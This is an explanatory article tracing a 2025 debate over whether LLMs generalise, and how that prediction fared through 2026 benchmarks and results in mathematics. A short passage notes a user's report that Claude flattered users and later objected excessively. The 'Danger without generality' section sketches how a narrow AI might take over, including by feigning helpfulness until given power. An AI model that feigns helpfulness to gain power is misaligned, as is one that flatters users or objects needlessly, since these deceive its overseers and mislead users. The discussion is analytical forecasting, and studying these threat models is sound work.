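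A broader objection was that people also transfer learning badly. One commenter said that almost all students fail to apply what they learned at school to anything new unless someone prompts them very explicitly. Another participant blamed the schools for this rather than the human brain. Either way, a single failure of transfer is weaker evidence that a model lacks general intelligence, because people fail in the same way and are considered generally intelligent. The objection does not address what surprised Sotala most, that models capable of much harder work fail at tasks a child could do.

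### Herd on memory and online learning

Eleven days before Sotala's post, Seth Herd argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that LLM agents would soon be able to learn on the job. Herd, who has published on the neuroscience of decision-making, compared present models to people with amnesia so severe that they cannot form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn which errors kept coming up, and better instructions can only partly make up for that. An agent that kept learning while in use, which is called online learning, would solve a problem once and remember the answer.

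Replying to Sotala, Herd argued that people generalise only rarely, and usually by thinking carefully. Undergraduates who have learned a puzzle seem not to apply what they learned when the names and appearances change. People cope because they remember the conclusions they reach. Herd wrote that reasoning training was already teaching LLMs to think carefully, and that memory systems could store the results. Developers can keep notes outside the model and retrieve the relevant ones, or train the model further on what it has worked out. Both techniques already existed, so Herd thought AGI needed "just integration and improvement". He thought even a transformer without such additions could reach human level, but developers would probably add memory first because it was much easier.

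Sotala answered that transformers might reach AGI, but that he expected it to take "at least a few breakthroughs more". He wrote that a single breakthrough, possibly memory, might be enough to fix the failures in his post. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the other exchange that longer reasoning might fix nearly all of them. He expected full AGI to need a few more abilities, which he had not discussed, to generalise beyond code, games and mathematics. He had also cut from the post his guess at what was missing, because it felt too speculative, so his expectation of a few more breakthroughs rests partly on reasons he did not give.

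Herd replied that no breakthroughs were necessary. Part of this dispute is about what counts as a breakthrough. If developers gradually improved today's memory systems until agents could learn a job, Herd would see his view confirmed, while Sotala could say that one of the breakthroughs he considered necessary had arrived. They also disagreed about how hard the work would be. Shortly after Herd's article, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of all its past conversations with a user, and Herd conceded that it did not yet work very well. A system with memory also keeps any mistakes that it can't recognize. One commenter, a programmer, had switched memory off for fear that a misunderstanding in one conversation would spoil all the later ones.

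Herd took up that problem in February 2026, in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as stopping to look for an error. Herd suggested that LLMs' lack of metacognition and memory explained much of Sotala's scepticism. His main evidence was a study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared people thinking aloud with the chains of thought of 18 models on the same problems. The models could monitor themselves in useful ways but often did not do so unprompted, much as Sotala had noticed. Prompting them to use the kind of thinking that helped most on a task improved some results a lot, but made results worse almost as often. A standing instruction to look for mistakes may therefore help less than Sotala's sketch suggests.

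### The record of earlier predictions

Eggsyntax, who had called generality a crux for AGI timelines the year before, found Sotala's view plausible but thought everyone should be quite uncertain. An approach that cannot generalise and one that can but is unreliable produce much the same failures. Each new model had also been better at avoiding some of these failures, such as losing track of a game board. Eggsyntax knew of no principled way to tell which tasks are new to a model trained on a large share of human knowledge. This is a problem for Sotala's argument, which assumes that the models had trained on many similar tasks. Eggsyntax favoured randomised tests and was building one in which models had to run experiments to discover the rules of an invented system.

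Eggsyntax also warned that people had repeatedly cited some failure as proof that LLMs could not reach AGI, only for newer models to overcome it within months. The main example was Gary Marcus, but models had also improved dramatically on eggsyntax's own list of challenges within four months.

Sotala agreed that this called for caution, but distinguished his claim from the kind Marcus makes. A Marcus-style prediction, he said, would be that LLMs will never solve the sliding puzzle or write a convincing toddler. Developers could disprove that by training a model on the task, whereas Sotala's prediction allowed for such training. Eggsyntax had not meant to equate the two, but still thought the poor record of such forecasts should count.

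Sotala replied that the record could be read the other way. Critics have always said that LLMs retrieve and recombine without producing truly new reasoning. He suggested that each release had proved them right, and that optimists had wrongly hoped each time that the latest benchmark scores showed something more. Eggsyntax called this "a very fair point". But when a model does a task that someone predicted it couldn't, it publicly disproves that prediction. The general criticism is compatible with any number of such successes, so its persistence is weaker evidence than it seems.

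Eggsyntax's objections about scaling were more successful. Eggsyntax suggested that the next tenfold increase in computing power might be taking longer because it was so expensive, and that OpenAI might be getting less out of its models than their size allowed because it had lost many of its best researchers. Eggsyntax had seen no figures showing that a given increase in computing power was producing less improvement than before, and Sotala had none to offer. Although Sotala had named scaling as his crux, he conceded that he had no strong theoretical reason to think it would stay stalled, and that its benefits "could just as well continue tomorrow".

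### Danger without generality

One commenter accepted that an AI with these weaknesses would not be fully general, but did not find that reassuring. The commenter argued that the first AI able to plan better than people might be less general than they are but far better at whatever it had trained on, including persuasion and strategy. It could still make elementary mistakes everywhere else.

The reply, apparently Sotala's, was that such a system might cause a catastrophe but would struggle to take over the world. An AI that was superhuman only at making bioweapons could kill everyone, but then nobody would be left to maintain the machines it ran on. One that crippled the world's computers would face a kind of war that nobody had fought before and that its training did not cover. Great persuaders win over some people but turn others against them. The most promising plan would be to be truly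 helpful until people handed over power, but that would be slow and give them time to inspect the system. The commenter was not convinced, and attributed the disagreement to having a lower opinion of how general human intelligence is.

The reply did not address the commenter's harder case, that an AI might be especially good at finding its own weak areas and building the training data to fix them. Sotala himself held that a little training would fix any one of the failures he described. An AI that could find and fix such failures quickly enough on its own might not need to generalise well.

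## How the prediction has fared, mid-2025 to December 2026

Sotala expected LLMs to score ever higher on tasks where a program can check the answer, but to generalise poorly to other tasks, produce few novel results and keep failing in new and puzzling ways. The scores did rise, as nearly everyone had expected. The evidence on his other three expectations is more mixed.

### Apple's puzzles

Two months after Sotala's post, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles similar to his sliding grid. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used four kinds of puzzle that they could enlarge one step at a time: moving discs between pegs (the Tower of Hanoi), swapping two sets of checkers, restacking blocks and ferrying a group across a river. They compared reasoning models with closely related models that did not write a long chain of thought, for example DeepSeek's R1 with DeepSeek's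 V3.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy, so the long chain of thought had only increased the puzzle size at which the models failed.

In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy disputed the original paper's conclusions, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the models had hit limits on how much they could write, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a solution's length is a poor guide to its difficulty.

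The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the point about length. Its shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and twelve need 4,095, though one simple rule generates every move. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve ten discs without error in about 36% of attempts and twelve discs in under 2%. On a graph, this drop would look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's accuracy per move stayed the same.

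The objections may not explain all of the failures. According to the newsletter The Signal, models barely improved when researchers gave them the exact algorithm, and in a July 2025 replication they still had trouble with moderately sized puzzles after the output limits were removed. But the models Apple tested solved small puzzles and failed at large ones, as people do. Sotala was surprised by failures on easy tasks, so the Apple results support his argument only weakly.

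### Ruthenis's four scenarios

In October 2025 Thane Ruthenis, whose bear case Sotala had endorsed in the spring, published a new forecast that cited Sotala's post. Ruthenis compared LLMs to sleepwalkers, who respond to fragments of familiar problems rather than the one in front of them. Ruthenis wrote that any single failure might disappear with the next model, but that the class of failures had persisted. For example, models often failed altered versions of the old riddle in which a surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son".

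A person needs only a minute or two for such a riddle, so these failures did not fit the trend of models completing longer and longer tasks. More reasoning did not reliably help, nor did having several agents check one another's work. Ruthenis laid out four ways things could go:

| Scenario | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Already awake | Present LLMs are generally intelligent and improve steadily into superintelligence | 5% |
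| Impending awakening | LLMs become generally intelligent in a sudden jump | 10% |
| Sleepwalking singularity | LLMs never become generally intelligent but automate research on LLMs anyway | 5% |
| Dead to the world | LLMs do neither | 80% |

At the end of the post, Ruthenis included in the 80% some outcomes in which LLMs do automate their own research but the result is disappointing. Ruthenis also declined to stand by the exact numbers.

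Ruthenis conceded in the forecast that LLMs could "basically automate formal math" in any of the four scenarios. A person can keep only a few concepts in mind at once and learn only so much in a lifetime, whereas an LLM can search a vast stock of known results for a trick that fits. In March, Ruthenis had accepted that LLMs solving mathematics might undermine the bear case. By October the case no longer depended on mathematics, which made it harder to disprove.

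### Longer tasks and a lost bet

In early 2026, after a period of scepticism about short timelines, many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, according to an update to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*.

Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, was one of the converts. In 2025 Wyeth had suspected that much of recent progress was an illusion created by tuning models to benchmarks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Wyeth expected the illusion to show in these estimates before they reached eight hours, and made a bet on task lengths with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

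Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 settled the bet. In *@Daniel Kokotajlo easily won our bet on task lengths*, Wyeth conceded and said very short timelines were now "more likely than not", though the bet was not the main reason for this view. Wyeth had already admitted to underestimating how far reasoning models could scale, but had also noted that LLMs still offered few convincing original insights, that agents were not very useful outside coding, and that models remained weak at long sequences of decisions, such as those in Pokémon.

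The software results behind this change of mood fit Sotala's forecast fairly well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) attributed them to how easily the work can be checked. An AI writes a set of tests for the program it has to build, then spends a very long time revising the program until it passes. According to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, agents given very precise specifications had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Yet of 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and only four reliably. Sotala had predicted progress where answers are easy to check, but nothing in his post suggests he expected AIs to complete jobs this large within a year.

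In a comment on 27 April 2026, Sotala explained why *AI 2027* did not persuade him to expect AGI within one to three years. He wrote that LLMs kept getting better at what developers explicitly trained them to do, while "still breaking relatively easily" on anything different enough. More training data had let them handle more everyday tasks, but he saw "no progress toward transcending their fundamental limits". He had been less firm a year earlier, when he thought longer reasoning might fix nearly all of his examples.

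### Results in mathematics

The clearest evidence against Sotala comes from mathematics. In 1966 Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed a problem about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. One mathematician had worked on the problem for many years when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof. The mathematician called the proof "quite surprising" because of the approach it rejected. In *The End of Mathematics* (August 2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt described the start of "a massive explosion of mathematical outputs".

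In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) contrasted the simple failures it studied with two further examples. One was AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The other was a report that the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics.

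Sotala's prediction of few novel results made no exception for mathematics, so that part of it was wrong.

Ruthenis argued more narrowly that proving a statement someone has already written down is a different task from inventing information theory or category theory. That claim still holds. People had posed all three problems above, so the results don't show whether LLMs can come up with new concepts of that kind.

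### What carries over to messier work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position in November 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had written that companies were paying experts to write examples for one specific skill after another. He took this to imply that their models still lacked "the critical core of learning", an argument close to Sotala's. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

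On 13 November, Patel (2026) forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel based this mainly on progress in fields with checkable answers and what that progress implied for AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still held that models lack basic learning capabilities and are therefore less productive at work.

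Patel therefore still shared much of Sotala's diagnosis but no longer expected a long wait. If AI can do AI research without generalising well, it might find the missing breakthroughs itself. Others remained more cautious. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

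The new forecasts did not persuade Sotala. Many of them drew on a November report that METR wrote after three months inside Anthropic. Readers took the report as evidence that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before. Sotala pointed to METR's warning that much of its evidence came from well-specified tasks and that the acceleration might not extend to messier ones. METR also warned that benchmarks might understate what the models could do, because scores on mathematics benchmarks were not rising much faster than before even as the models solved famous problems.

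One participant in the discussion challenged the sceptics to show that skill at well-specified tasks is separate from skill at other tasks, that five years of progress had barely improved the latter, and that faster AI research would not improve it either. Another participant had recently raised their estimate of the chance of AI that beats experts within a year, from about 10% to 30%. They gave more weight to the results in mathematics and computer science than to METR's report.

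In a reply, apparently Sotala gave an example of the missing ability. The writer said that people reading an article test its claims against their understanding of the world. Claude, by the writer's account, tended to flatter users up to Opus 4.6, then began objecting to the slightest thing when Anthropic tried to correct this. It seemed to the writer that Claude had learned rules about when to disagree but had no coherent view on which to base its disagreement. The example extends what Sotala wrote about sycophancy in 2025, but it is one user's impression.

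### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, is the closest thing to a systematic test of whether puzzling failures keep appearing. It consists of 544 simple prompts, many with pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

Kelly and colleagues started from failures people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions to test basic abilities such as counting, arithmetic and following awkward instructions. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, easy for people and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five recent models also had to miss it at least once in four attempts. They expanded each chosen question into a family of four closely related prompts, making 136 families.

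They tested 18 models. The top five did very well on single attempts but less well when they had to succeed every time:

| Measure | What the model has to do | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Answer a prompt correctly in a single attempt | 96–98% |
| family pass@4 | Succeed on a family at least once in four attempts | 100% |
| family pass⁴ | Answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts | 85.8% on average, from 80.5% to 92.4% |

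The gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models, so even the model with the smallest gap was inconsistent on about one family in thirteen.

Passing a family requires sixteen correct answers. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The top five did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in a minority of families, which random slips alone cannot explain. But the top five also succeeded at least once on every family, which suggests unreliable abilities more than absent ones.

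*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on the exam. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Pictures accompanied 316 of the 544 prompts (58%). Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

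Sotala's examples were all text, so this result favours his revision of April 2025. Results on SimpleBench also favour it. The benchmark has more than 200 text questions, many of them trick questions of the sort Ruthenis described. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and for a time the best model, Claude Fable, was just behind at 81.9%. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model.

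Sotala was right that new failures would keep turning up. A year after his post, the DeepMind team needed only about two months to assemble 321 questions that met its criteria. But because the team selected questions that models had missed, the scores don't measure how often LLMs fail simple tasks in general. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them. It is also offering $50,000 in prizes until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

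### Scaling or new ideas

Sotala's argument depended on whether scaling would again improve generalisation at its old rate. Some of the recent evidence is hard to apply to that question. One participant in the discussion of METR's report gave little weight to benchmark scores but a lot to an Anthropic chart on pre-training efficiency. Partly because of that chart, the participant now expected the kinds of models in 2027 that they had previously expected in 2028.

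Gains in efficiency can fall between scaling and a breakthrough. They come from changes to the method, so they do not show that scaling has resumed its earlier progress. But they can consist of many small improvements, none of them a breakthrough, that get more out of the same computing power.

Settling the question would require knowing which changes in method fixed which failures, and whether any of those changes gave the models a new ability.
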